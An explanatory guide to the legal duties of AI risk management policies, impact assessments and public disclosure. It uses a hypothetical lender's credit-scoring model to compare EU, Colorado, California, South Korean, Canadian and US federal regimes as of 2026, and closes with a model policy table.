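# Risk management policies, impact assessments and public disclosure of mitigation measures for AI systems

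## What the three duties are and where they come from

Some laws impose three duties on organisations that build AI systems, or use them to make decisions about people's jobs, credit, housing or health care. The organisation must write a risk management policy, which sets out the rules for finding, recording and reducing the risks of its AI systems and who is responsible. It must carry out an impact assessment, a documented study of whom one system may harm in one use, how, and what the organisation will do about it. It must also publish a statement of which systems it has and how it manages their risks. These duties developed separately, mostly in environmental law, bank supervision and data protection, and lawmakers only recently combined them for AI.

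A hypothetical lender shows how the three duties connect. It receives 40,000 loan applications a year and scores every applicant with a model that it buys from a vendor. Its risk management policy covers all its AI systems, including the credit-scoring model, a fraud filter and a tool that ranks job applicants. The policy might require that someone outside the team that wants a model test it before it goes into use. In the impact assessment, staff work out what the policy's general rules mean for this model, these applicants and this kind of loan. They might find that the model scores people with short credit histories inaccurately, and decide that a loan officer will read those files. In its public statement, the lender then tells applicants, journalists and anyone else that it scores applications by machine, and how it deals with the risk of unfair refusals.

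Each step depends on the one before it. Without a policy, the staff who assess the model would have to decide for themselves how much testing is enough and who may stop a launch, probably while colleagues pushed for it to go ahead. Without an assessment, the lender could publish only its intentions. The assessment can also change the policy. If it reveals a problem that nobody foresaw, the lender should rewrite the policy, and the new version then applies to the fraud filter too.

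The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* of 2024 combined all three duties in one act. The state repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with a law that *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) describes as less expansive and centred on transparency. The bill's text still serves as a model because it ties the policy, the assessment and the statement to the same systems and risks, and specifies what a vendor must provide to make the assessment possible.

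Under that text, one policy could have covered several systems. The lender would have assessed its credit model at least once a year, and again within ninety days of any substantial modification, though one assessment could have served for a set of comparable systems. The statement would have gone on the lender's website. The attorney general could have demanded the policy, the assessment and the records behind it, but the act exempted all of these from the state's open records law. An applicant would therefore have read a summary that only the attorney general could compare with the documents underneath. (Telling an individual applicant that a machine is involved, and giving reasons after a refusal, was a separate duty in the same act. It is easy to confuse with the public statement, which addresses everybody.)

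### The terms

A developer builds an AI system, or substantially changes one, and supplies it to others. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work. Here the vendor is the developer and the lender is the deployer. The EU AI Act calls the developer a "provider", and its Article 3 definition includes a company that has someone else develop a system and then puts it into service under its own name. So a lender that commissions a model and brands it as its own is a provider.

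The roles can also shift after the purchase, for example if the lender retrains the model on its own past loans. Under the Colorado text, an organisation that deliberately changed a system became a developer as well if the change created a new and reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. It would have had to provide the developer's paperwork only if it passed the system on to an unaffiliated company.

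A high-risk system is one that a law singles out because its use can seriously affect people's safety, rights or access to important services. The EU Act does this largely by listing uses in annexes. Colorado's act instead defined a system as high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision. Such a decision had a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a person got any of eight listed things, including jobs, housing, insurance and loans. To be a substantial factor, the system's output had to help in making the decision and be capable of changing its outcome. This was broad enough that a lender could not have escaped the duties by having a loan officer sign every refusal, if the officer saw the system's score and relied on it. The lender could have used the same vendor's software to forecast next year's total defaults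 without any of these duties, because that forecast would not decide anything about an individual applicant.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of ...". Colorado's duties covered only algorithmic discrimination, which the act defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age, disability, limited English or another protected characteristic. If the lender's model is inaccurate but refuses creditworthy borrowers at the same rate in every group, the harm to those borrowers falls under the EU definition but not Colorado's.

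A mitigation measure is anything that makes a harm less likely or less severe, or corrects it afterwards. Having the loan officer reread files with short credit histories is one example, and an appeal that works is another. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the measures are in place. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 400 applicants a year and the loan officer catches 250 of those errors. The other 150 applicants are still wrongly refused, and someone at the lender has to decide whether that is acceptable. Article 3 does not define residual risk, but the idea is older than AI law. In 2011, American bank supervisors told banks that even skilled modelling and robust validation would leave some risk in any model.

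### Why developer and deployer each carry part of the work

The vendor built the model but has never met the applicants, which is a problem with putting all the duties on the vendor, even though that would be simpler. If many of the lender's customers are seasonal farm workers who earn their income in four months of the year, a vendor who trained the model on salaried borrowers may not know that such customers exist. The lender knows them well but cannot tell from the outside how the model treats an irregular income, or whether the training data included any cases like it.

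The EU's legislators reasoned in Recital 93 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, that risk can come from how a system is designed and how people use it. They considered deployers best placed to spot risks the developer did not foresee, because deployers know the context and the people affected. Deployers should therefore follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep records (Recital 91). Developers, in turn, should make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to understand and evaluate them (Recital 72).

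Colorado's text was more specific about what has to pass between the two. The vendor would have given the lender:

- a statement of the model's foreseeable uses and of uses known to be harmful;
- summaries of the kinds of data behind it, and its known limitations, including risks of discrimination;
- an account of how the vendor tested it and what the vendor did to reduce those risks;
- guidance on how a person should monitor it in use.

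The act mentioned model cards and dataset cards, short standard descriptions of a model or a dataset, as ways to provide this information. With these cards, the lender could consider questions only it can answer, such as whether the training data includes people like its farm workers.

The vendor, however, had to supply material for the assessment only "to the extent feasible" and did not have to disclose trade secrets. The lender had to cover only what it reasonably knew or could obtain. A vendor who withheld information could therefore leave the lender with a thin assessment that still satisfied the law. A careful lender would have to fill that gap itself, through the purchase contract or its own tests.

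### Where the duties come from

Impact assessments began in environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study how a proposed action would affect the human environment, and courts held that it also applied to private projects that need federal money or permits. The Act contributed the practice of doing the study before the decision, while changing course is still easy, and of comparing the proposal with alternatives, including not building at all. For the lender, considering that last alternative means asking how its applicants would fare if loan officers went on deciding by hand.

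Environmental assessment also shows that nobody knows at the outset what an assessment should cover. *Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 report from the research institute Data & Society, describes how decades of litigation, legislation and scholarship widened the list of environmental impacts until it ranged from chemical pollution to traffic patterns and damage to archaeological sites. AI impact assessments are at the start of that process. There is some dispute about how much good environmental assessment has done. Its supporters usually claim only that it made agencies more sensitive to environmental values and kept the public informed.

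The risk management policy owes most to bank supervision. Banks used statistical models to grant credit long before anyone regulated AI, and in 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out how to control them in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The guidance traced model risk to two main causes. A model may contain errors, or people may misuse a sound one, for instance on a new kind of customer. This is close to the later split between developer and deployer. The guidance called for organisational controls: written policies that the board or its delegates approve and review every year, an inventory of all models, and "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who are independent of the model's builders and have enough standing to get the model changed.

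They also covered the lender's situation. A bank that buys a model should require evidence from the vendor of how the model was developed and tested, and should then validate its own use of it. If the code is secret, the bank can still change one input at a time and see how the score changes, or compare the results with another model's. In April 2026 the supervisors replaced this text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps effective challenge and the validation of vendor models. The new guidance is looser in other ways. It sets no enforceable standards, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative and agentic AI (systems that produce text or images, or carry out tasks on their own). It still covers ordinary credit-scoring models.

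The bank guidance does not cover harm to loan applicants. The 2011 text defines model risk as financial loss, poor business decisions or damage to the bank's reputation, and the 2026 text narrows it to adverse financial consequences. A model that rejected creditworthy borrowers from one neighbourhood might cost the bank very little. A lender that based its AI policy on this guidance would get good procedures, but they would be designed to protect the lender rather than applicants.

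Data protection law added a focus on individuals. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for risky uses of personal data, assessing the risks to people's rights and freedoms. The requirement applies to companies as well as public bodies, so the lender may already be familiar with the process. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) criticise DPIAs because organisations do not share the results with the public and no outside researchers review them.

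Reisman and colleagues, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed a more open process for public agencies. Before acquiring an automated decision system, an agency would publish what it planned to use and its own assessment of the likely effects, invite comments, and arrange for outside researchers to study the system once it was running. People could challenge an inadequate assessment, in court if necessary. One of their cases was New Orleans, where the company Palantir had given the police its data analysis platform for free, which made it less visible to the city council. Journalists exposed the arrangement, and the mayor's office let the contract lapse. An assessment triggered only by a purchase would have missed the platform, so they asked for one however an agency obtained a system.

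The public notice in this proposal is a fairly direct forerunner of the public statement. Colorado's text also has a counterpart to the self-assessment, and it extends both requirements to private companies. But it includes no access for outside researchers, no comment process and no way for the public to contest a poor assessment.

Data & Society's report explains why such omissions matter. It adopts a definition of accountability in which one party must explain its conduct to another, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. A lender that assesses its own model and keeps the result on file has not explained its conduct to anyone. Under the Colorado text, the attorney general would have been the only other party. The report also separates impacts, which an assessor can measure, from harms, which people suffer. For example, a gap in error rates between men and women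 is an impact, and losing a job because of it is a harm. Some harms involve no error. Police use of facial recognition can frighten people away from a demonstration even when the system works perfectly. Similarly, an assessor who checks only the lender's error rates could miss the harm from a score that predicts default accurately but shuts the same poor district out of credit year after year.

When Selbst (2021) wrote *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Canada already required such assessments, but it was unclear whether private firms would do them honestly. Selbst doubted it. A firm holds nearly all the relevant knowledge, which gives it wide discretion over what it examines, and it wants to make a profit and avoid lawsuits. Selbst says an assessment should make builders think about harm early and leave a record of what they decided and why. He expects it to change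 how builders think only in firms that feel some obligation beyond compliance. The record is worth having even from reluctant firms, because regulators need that information to write well-informed rules. This argument assumes the record reaches someone outside the firm, so it is much stronger for documents that a regulator or the public reads than for ones that stay in the firm's files.

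## Finding out which duties apply

Whether the lender owes any of the three duties depends on its role, what it uses a system for, where the affected people live, whether an exemption applies, and the date. It should check these in that order, separately for each system, because the answers differ for the credit-scoring model, the fraud filter and the hiring tool. If it starts with the exemptions, it might learn that California exempts most financial data, stop there, and overlook the hiring tool, which that exemption does not cover.

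The answers also depend on facts about the lender. Suppose it is a US company with 300 employees, annual revenue of about $60 million and no banking licence. It makes personal loans in Colorado, California and Ireland, and its vendor first sold the credit-scoring model in the EU in 2025.

### Role and use

For all three systems the lender is a deployer, as long as it uses them as the vendors intended. It could become a developer without writing any code, because under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for scoring loan applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, requires the original supplier to give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures,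 and access for testing. But a supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The lender should read the supplier's terms before repurposing a system this way, or it could take on a developer's duties without the supplier's help in meeting them.

Annex III of the EU Act lists high-risk uses of AI. The list includes recruitment and evaluating individuals' creditworthiness, so it covers the hiring tool and the credit-scoring model. It does not cover the fraud filter, because it makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The Act exempts some listed systems if they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never if they profile individuals. Credit scoring is profiling, so the credit-scoring model remains high-risk.

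Not every high-risk system requires an impact assessment. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from public bodies, from private companies that provide public services, and from deployers that score credit or price life and health insurance. The lender would therefore have to assess its credit-scoring model but not its hiring tool, even though a job can matter as much to someone as a loan.

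California and Colorado rely less on lists than on how much a system contributes to a decision. Both states regulate "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), including in lending and hiring, but they treat human reviewers differently. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two tests. In California, a system counts only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. The lender's hiring tool therefore falls outside California's rules if a recruiter knows how to interpret its ranking, reviews it together with the other relevant information, and has the authority to decide otherwise. In Colorado, the tool would still count if its ranking was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome.

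The meaning of "affected the outcome" is in dispute. The Colorado attorney general's interim draft rules of 6 October 2026 would presume that an output influenced a decision if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision matched it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful loan officer who independently reaches the same answer as the model would also trigger the presumption. The objection seems correct but incomplete, since the draft also lets a deployer rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the officer independently reviewed substantial information. In practice, a lender that wants to rely on its officers' judgement would need a record of what they looked at.

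### Place and size

Whether these laws apply generally depends on where the affected people are, so the location of the lender's US headquarters matters little. Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers a deployer outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU, and having Irish applicants is enough to meet that condition. Colorado's new law covers anyone doing business in the state. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the law protects Colorado residents, including job applicants, and nonresidents when the decision concerns their access to something in Colorado.

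California applies its rules only to businesses above one of three thresholds, which Zweifel-Keegan gives as roughly $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing that information. The lender is covered because of its revenue, though its 40,000 applications alone would not be enough. Colorado's law has no size threshold and also applies to nonprofits, so a credit charity with four employees could have duties there even if it has none in California.

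### Exemptions for financial firms and small deployers

California's privacy law exempts personal information already covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. That includes most of what people submit when they apply for a personal loan. California's law therefore largely doesn't apply to the credit-scoring model, but it does apply to the hiring tool if no recruiter meaningfully reviews its rankings. Colorado's new law has no such exemption, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) predicts that Colorado's rules will drive AI policy more generally because they cover data that California exempts.

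In Colorado, creditors that already have to send notices under federal credit law may be able to adapt them instead of sending a second set. Colorado also excludes fraud prevention from its list of consequential decisions, as the EU does, so the lender's fraud filter is outside both laws.

The repealed Colorado act of 2024 had broader exemptions, and lawmakers elsewhere may copy them. A deployer with fewer than fifty full-time employees could have skipped the policy, the assessment and the public statement if it used the system only as the developer intended, did not train the system on its own data, and gave consumers any assessment the developer had made. The lender has too many employees to qualify. Even a lender with thirty employees would have lost the exemption by retraining the model on its past loans. This makes sense, because the vendor's assessment would no longer describe the model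 in use.

Under a separate exemption, the 2024 text treated banks and credit unions as compliant if they were subject to examination under guidance on high-risk AI that was substantially similar to the act and required at least regular audits for discrimination. The bank supervisors' guidance on model risk would probably not have been enough by itself, since it addresses losses to the bank. A lender without a banking licence could not have used this exemption.

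In the EU, a financial firm can meet the deployer's duty to monitor a system by following the internal governance rules already imposed by financial services law, but this does not excuse it from the FRIA. Smaller companies get some relief, which the 2026 amendments extended to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines these as companies that are too large to count as small or medium-sized, employ fewer than 750 people, and have either annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The lender would qualify, but most of the relief concerns developers' paperwork. Its benefit as a deployer would be a lower maximum fine. For breaching the ordinary deployer duties, it could be fined up to 3% of its turnover, about $1.8 million, while a large company could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

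### Dates

An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems. For listed uses, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators postponed the duties mainly because the technical standards for showing compliance were late and the national supervisory authorities were not set up on time. They concluded that keeping the old date risked a significant and unjustified increase in costs.

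The lender may be exempt even after the new date, because a high-risk system already on the EU market before 2 December 2027 comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the explanatory paragraphs of the amending regulation, the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on the market. If the vendor sold its first copy in 2025 and never redesigns the model, the lender could install a new copy in 2029 without having to do a FRIA. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

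This gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline and then leave the design alone, including the parts that work badly. It is also unclear which design changes count as significant. For example, credit models need retraining as the economy shifts, and the regulation does not specify whether retraining on newer data counts. The lender should ask the vendor for the date of the first EU sale and a log of changes since then. It must still carry out a data protection impact assessment for its Irish applicants, because EU data protection law has required one for this kind of automated scoring since 2018.

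### The regimes side by side

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026 and lists loan screening among its high-impact uses. Companies that develop high-impact AI, or offer products and services with it, must have a risk management plan. The final enforcement decree requires them to post the plan's main points on their websites, apart from trade secrets. They need only make efforts to carry out an impact assessment. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company that is unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the science ministry to decide.

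California's regulations require a business to do a risk assessment before it starts using automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for a significant decision. For uses that began before 2026, the business has until 31 December 2027 to do the assessment. It must report to the state privacy agency that it has done the assessment but does not have to publish it. The separate rules on notices, access and opting out apply from 1 January 2027.

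Two other regimes apply only to governments. Since 2020, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to assess systems that make or support administrative decisions and to publish the results. In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum practices, including an impact assessment, to high-impact AI. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. These rules would affect the lender's vendor if it sold the same model to a government that makes farm loans.

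As of December 2026, the regimes compare as follows.

| Regime | Who has duties | Risk management policy | Impact assessment | Public statement | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed uses | Developers and deployers | Developers only | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that score credit or price life and health insurance | Developers and public-sector deployers register in an EU database, mostly public | 2 December 2027 |
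| EU AI Act, regulated products | Developers and deployers | Developers only | No FRIA | No | 2 August 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Companies that develop high-impact AI or offer services with it | Yes | Must make efforts | Yes, main points of the plan | 22 January 2026, with no fines for at least a year |
| California, privacy regulations | Businesses above a size threshold | No | Yes, unpublished | No, only notices to individuals | Assessments: 1 January 2026 for new uses, 31 December 2027 for older ones |
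| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers | No | No | No, only notices about use and refusals | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |
| Canada, federal directive | Federal departments | No separate policy | Yes | Yes, the results | 1 April 2020 |
| US, M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Yes, as compliance plans and minimum practices | Yes, for high-impact AI | Partly: plans, lists of uses and summaries of waivers | 3 April 2026 for the minimum practices |

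For its credit-scoring model, the lender has to carry out at most one FRIA, in Ireland. None of these laws requires it to have a risk management policy for the model or to tell the public how it reduces the risks. If it does either, the reason will be good practice, a contract or a regulator's expectations.

### How Colorado dropped the three duties

This would have been different under Colorado's 2024 act. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, calling it a "complex compliance regime" that the legislature should simplify. Legislators tried and failed to rewrite it in 2025, in the regular session and in a special session that Polis called partly for that purpose. They did agree to delay its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to Proskauer, a law firm that advises employers.

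On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of the language model Grok, sued to block the act. It argued that the act violated free speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague, and denied equal protection of the law. The US Justice Department moved to join the suit two weeks later. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the department argued the act denied equal protection because it "compels discrimination". Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old act was due to take effect.

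The new law drops the duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also drops the requirements for a risk management programme, an impact assessment, reports to the attorney general and a website statement on how a deployer manages its risks. Instead, the lender must tell applicants that it uses ADMT. Within 30 days of refusing an applicant or offering much worse terms, it must explain the decision and the part the technology played. The applicant can then ask the lender to correct inaccurate data, but not scores or predictions. The applicant can also ask for a review, where commercially reasonable, by a trained person with the power to change the result.

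The vendor's duty to give customers documentation about the system largely survived, so a lender that wanted to assess its model voluntarily would still receive much of the material it needed. The law also voids any contract term that shifts one party's liability for discrimination onto the other, so the lender cannot use the purchase agreement to pass its liability to the vendor.

The Colorado attorney general must adopt detailed rules before 1 January 2027. The office's rulemaking page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, lists 11 August as the filing date of the first draft and 26 October as the date of the public hearing. The October interim draft was still open to changes at that hearing, about two months before the deadline.

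Even finished rules may have little force at first. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), issued in the xAI case on 27 April, bars the attorney general from enforcing either the old act or its replacement for any violation up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. As the order stands, those violations would remain exempt even if xAI lost. For example, if the lender failed to send a required explanation in February 2027 and the court ruled in June, the state could not pursue that failure after the ruling.

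Lawyers have read xAI's deadline for making that request in two ways. The order gives the company 28 days from when the state adopts final rules "implementing" the 2024 act or a law that replaces or amends it. Davis Wright Tremaine counted from the new legislation, which gives a deadline of 11 June 2026. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) counts from the final rules, which would put the deadline in early 2027 if the attorney general finishes at the end of December. The second reading fits the wording better, because "implementing" naturally applies to both the old act and any replacement. Under that reading, the pause could last well into 2027. The suit may narrow in the meantime, since the legislature has removed many of the provisions xAI attacked.

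### Other states and federal pre-emption

No other state has adopted Colorado's original combination, but several have narrower laws that could apply to the hiring tool if the lender recruits there. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions. New York City requires an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and a published summary. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut employers have had to disclose since 1 October 2026 whether AI played a part in mass layoffs. Texas bans AI systems designed to discriminate unlawfully but does not require private companies to assess their systems.

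The federal government wants fewer state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court, and the White House published a framework for national legislation in March 2026. According to *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the xAI case was the first time the federal government had moved to invalidate a state AI law under that order. The pressure has continued since Colorado repealed its ban on algorithmic discrimination. In July 2026, two months after the repeal, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a federal proposal that singled out the ban.

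However, an executive order cannot cancel a state statute. Only an act of Congress, a court ruling or a valid federal regulation can do that, so the lender should treat each state law as binding until one of those displaces it. Although the administration joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, it is not opposed to all such paperwork and requires its own agencies to complete impact assessments.

### Whether the duties cost too much

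Cost and complexity were the main arguments for both the Colorado repeal and the EU delay. Colorado's narrower law still draws these complaints. Crenshaw points out that the attorney general's office has published no quantitative estimate of its rules' cost, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but Crenshaw replies that this promise is not binding and that businesses cannot plan around it.

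Some of the Chamber's examples are specific enough to judge. The interim draft would require a deployer to name each source of the personal data behind an adverse decision, including data brokers, and would presume that the deployer knows where its vendors got their information. The deployer would also have fifteen days to list every third party that held relevant data outside its control. The lender could fairly easily name a credit bureau it pays directly. Tracing a broker's own suppliers is much harder, and Crenshaw's proposal to stop at the direct source seems reasonable there. The proposal to disclose only categories of source is weaker, because an applicant who learns that "a data broker" supplied a wrong address does not know whom to ask for a correction.

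Few figures exist for the cost of the duties themselves. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that human oversight of a high-risk system would cost a deployer €5,000 to €8,000 a year where it was needed. That is 13 to 20 cents for each of the lender's 40,000 applications, but €12.50 to €20 each for a credit union with 400. These figures exclude the FRIA, and by 2026 the EU's legislators had concluded that the overall compliance burden was heavier than expected, so the true costs are probably higher. Still, the calculation shows why the cost argument is much stronger for small deployers than for large ones. It supports an exemption like the one in Colorado's 2024 text better than a repeal for everyone.

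Duplication is the other serious complaint, and banking and technology groups raised conflicts with existing laws at the October hearing. The EU's 2026 amendments address duplication without repealing the FRIA requirement. They let a deployer reuse the relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment in the FRIA, and require the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire that simplifies the rest.

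Consumer groups reply that the amended Colorado law keeps the paperwork without the protections. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, describes the lost duties as important safety and testing requirements. It adds that many of the industries most likely to use these systems are exempt from the remaining requirements, and that individuals cannot sue under the law. At the October hearing, EPIC's counsel Kara Williams called the draft rules a positive step but warned that many of them would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

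Their case is strongest for problems that applicants cannot detect from individual notices. Suppose the lender's model wrongly refuses 150 people a year, most of them seasonal workers. Each gets an explanation, and a few ask for a review and win. None of them can see the other refusals, so they cannot tell that the model handles irregular incomes badly, and the lender has no duty to look. An impact assessment would require the lender to check for that pattern before the first refusal. Under the new law, discovering the problem is left to applicants who have already lost the loan, and no estimate of what compliance costs businesses includes that harm.

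## Writing the risk management policy

A lender will notice that its credit-scoring model handles irregular incomes badly only if someone has the job of checking, a limit to compare the results with, and the authority to act on them. The risk management policy assigns that job, sets the limit and grants the authority in advance. The lender would be writing its policy voluntarily, so it can borrow freely from Colorado's repealed 2024 act, the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act.

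### What the legal texts require

Colorado's section 6-1-1703(2) comes closest to what a deployer needs. It required a policy and programme that specified the "principles, processes, and personnel" a deployer uses to identify, document and mitigate foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A useful test of any draft is whether it covers all three. A policy that contains only principles commits the lender to fairness but assigns no work. If it adds processes but doesn't say who is responsible for them, each department can assume that another one runs the tests.

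The Colorado General Assembly did not prescribe a length or a format. The policy had to be reasonable given recognised frameworks, the deployer's size and complexity, the nature and intended uses of its systems, and the sensitivity and volume of its data. These factors can conflict. The lender has only 300 employees, which supports having a short policy and a part-time risk officer, but it handles the income and debt records of 40,000 applicants a year. A reasonable policy might be ten pages, with detailed rules for the credit model and the hiring tool and a paragraph on the fraud filter. If a deployer complied with the whole section and any rules the attorney general added, it would have been presumed to have used reasonable care, and the attorney general would have had to rebut that presumption to win a case against it.

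Article 9 of the EU Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to manage risk continuously throughout the system's life. The developer looks for risks, adopts measures against them, tests the system, and starts again when monitoring reveals something new. Article 17 makes this process part of a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures that also covers design, data, incident reports, records and the responsibilities of managers and staff.

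Both articles bind the vendor. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, shows that Article 9 covers only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The vendor can do little about a loan officer who has four minutes for each file, so the lender's own policy has to deal with risks of that kind.

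Article 34 of South Korea's AI Basic Act binds companies that use high-impact AI in their services. Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024) lists its requirements: a risk management plan, measures to explain the system, a plan to protect users, human supervision, and records of these measures. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the more detailed drafts the government issued in September 2025. Companies would need written policies, accountable roles, and a review by technical, legal and ethics staff. A deployer could count measures the developer had already taken, as long as the deployer did not substantially change what the system does. This would avoid duplicate work, but it cannot sensibly extend to things only the deployer controls, such as the time an officer spends on a file.

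### The parts of the policy

Together, these texts suggest a policy with twelve parts. For each part, the table gives a weak clause, a usable clause, and a sign that the part is written down but not followed. The numbers are illustrative, and "listed groups" are the groups the lender has identified as at risk, such as seasonal workers.

| Part | Weak clause | Usable clause | Sign that it exists only on paper |
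|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and inventory | "This policy covers our AI systems." | "No team may use an AI system, even on a free trial, until the risk officer has entered its purpose, vendor, version and owner in the inventory." | Staff log in to tools that the inventory omits. |
| Roles and the power to stop | "Senior management oversees AI risk." | "The head of lending owns the credit model's risks. The risk officer may suspend the model at once. Only the chief executive may restart it, with written reasons." | Nobody on duty knows how to switch the model off. |
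| Finding risks | "Teams consider potential risks." | "Before launch and every year, the owner lists who could suffer and how, using refusals, complaints, vendor documents and interviews with officers and borrowers." | The credit model and the hiring tool have the same list of risks. |
| Acceptable risk | "We keep risks acceptably low." | "The model may not run if officers rereading its refusals would overturn more than 3% in any listed group. Only the board may grant an exception, in writing." | The limit is newer than the test results. |
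| Testing | "We test our models thoroughly." | "Before launch, the model scores last year's applications. Officers who cannot see the scores reread 400 of the files it would refuse from each listed group." | Every test on file is a pass. |
| Approval | "Management approves high-risk systems." | "The risk officer approves one version for one use, for at most twelve months." | Approvals are dated after the launch. |
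| Vendors | "Vendors must obey the law." | "We buy a model only if the contract gives us test results by group, known limitations and 30 days' notice of changes." | The sales brochure is the only vendor document on file. |
| Human oversight | "A person reviews every decision." | "An officer reads each file with an irregular income before seeing the score, has fifteen minutes for it, and may approve the loan without a manager's consent." | Officers sign 40 refusals an hour. |
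| Complaints and incidents | "We take complaints seriously." | "Staff log every complaint about a scored refusal. Three with the same cause in a month start an investigation, and we tell the vendor within two days." | The log is empty, but the call centre hears complaints every week. |
| Training | "Staff receive AI training." | "Officers may review files only after finding eight of ten planted errors in practice files." | Everyone watched the same video. |
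| Records | "We keep appropriate records." | "We keep each score, model version, decision and reason for three years, and every assessment until three years after we retire the model." | Nobody can explain a refusal from last March. |
| Review | "We review this policy periodically." | "The risk officer reviews the policy every January and after every suspension, and reports the changes to the board." | Only the date differs between versions. |

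### Systems, roles and the power to stop

The rest of the policy applies only to systems in the inventory, so the inventory should list the AI systems the lender uses, whether or not it bought them. A recruiter could start ranking candidates with a free trial account, which would not appear in the purchasing records. The inventory should also include the fraud filter. The high-risk rules do not cover it, but it can still block an honest applicant, and someone may later find a second use for it.

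The lender can assign roles by adapting a scheme written for much larger companies. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital department, concerns developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It separates risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At the lender, the board could oversee risk, the head of lending could own the credit model's risks, the risk officer could support and monitor, and an internal auditor could provide assurance by checking that the others do their work. In a company of 300, one person may have to fill two of these roles, but the head of lending should not also be the auditor, because they would be checking their own work.

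A policy that allows the risk officer to suspend the model should also name a fallback so that lending can continue, such as returning to the last approved version or taking only the affected group out of automated scoring. The lender receives about 160 applications per working day. If an officer needs half an hour to decide one by hand, suspending the model without a fallback creates 80 hours of work a day, enough for ten officers. With only three available, the risk officer will hesitate to suspend it. In Ireland, suspension may be mandatory once the high-risk rules apply to the lender's model, because Article 26 of the EU Act requires a deployer to suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

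### Limits, tests and approval

The policy needs to specify who looks for risks, when, and with what evidence. The impact assessment covers how to find them. Article 9 requires developers to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and the lender should do the same. For instance, a manager might use the loan score to screen job applicants or to set credit card limits, a use the vendor never tested. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard on quality management from the two main European standards bodies, adds consultation. In its example, the developer of a system for recruiting or managing workers should ask workers and their representatives which effects to investigate.

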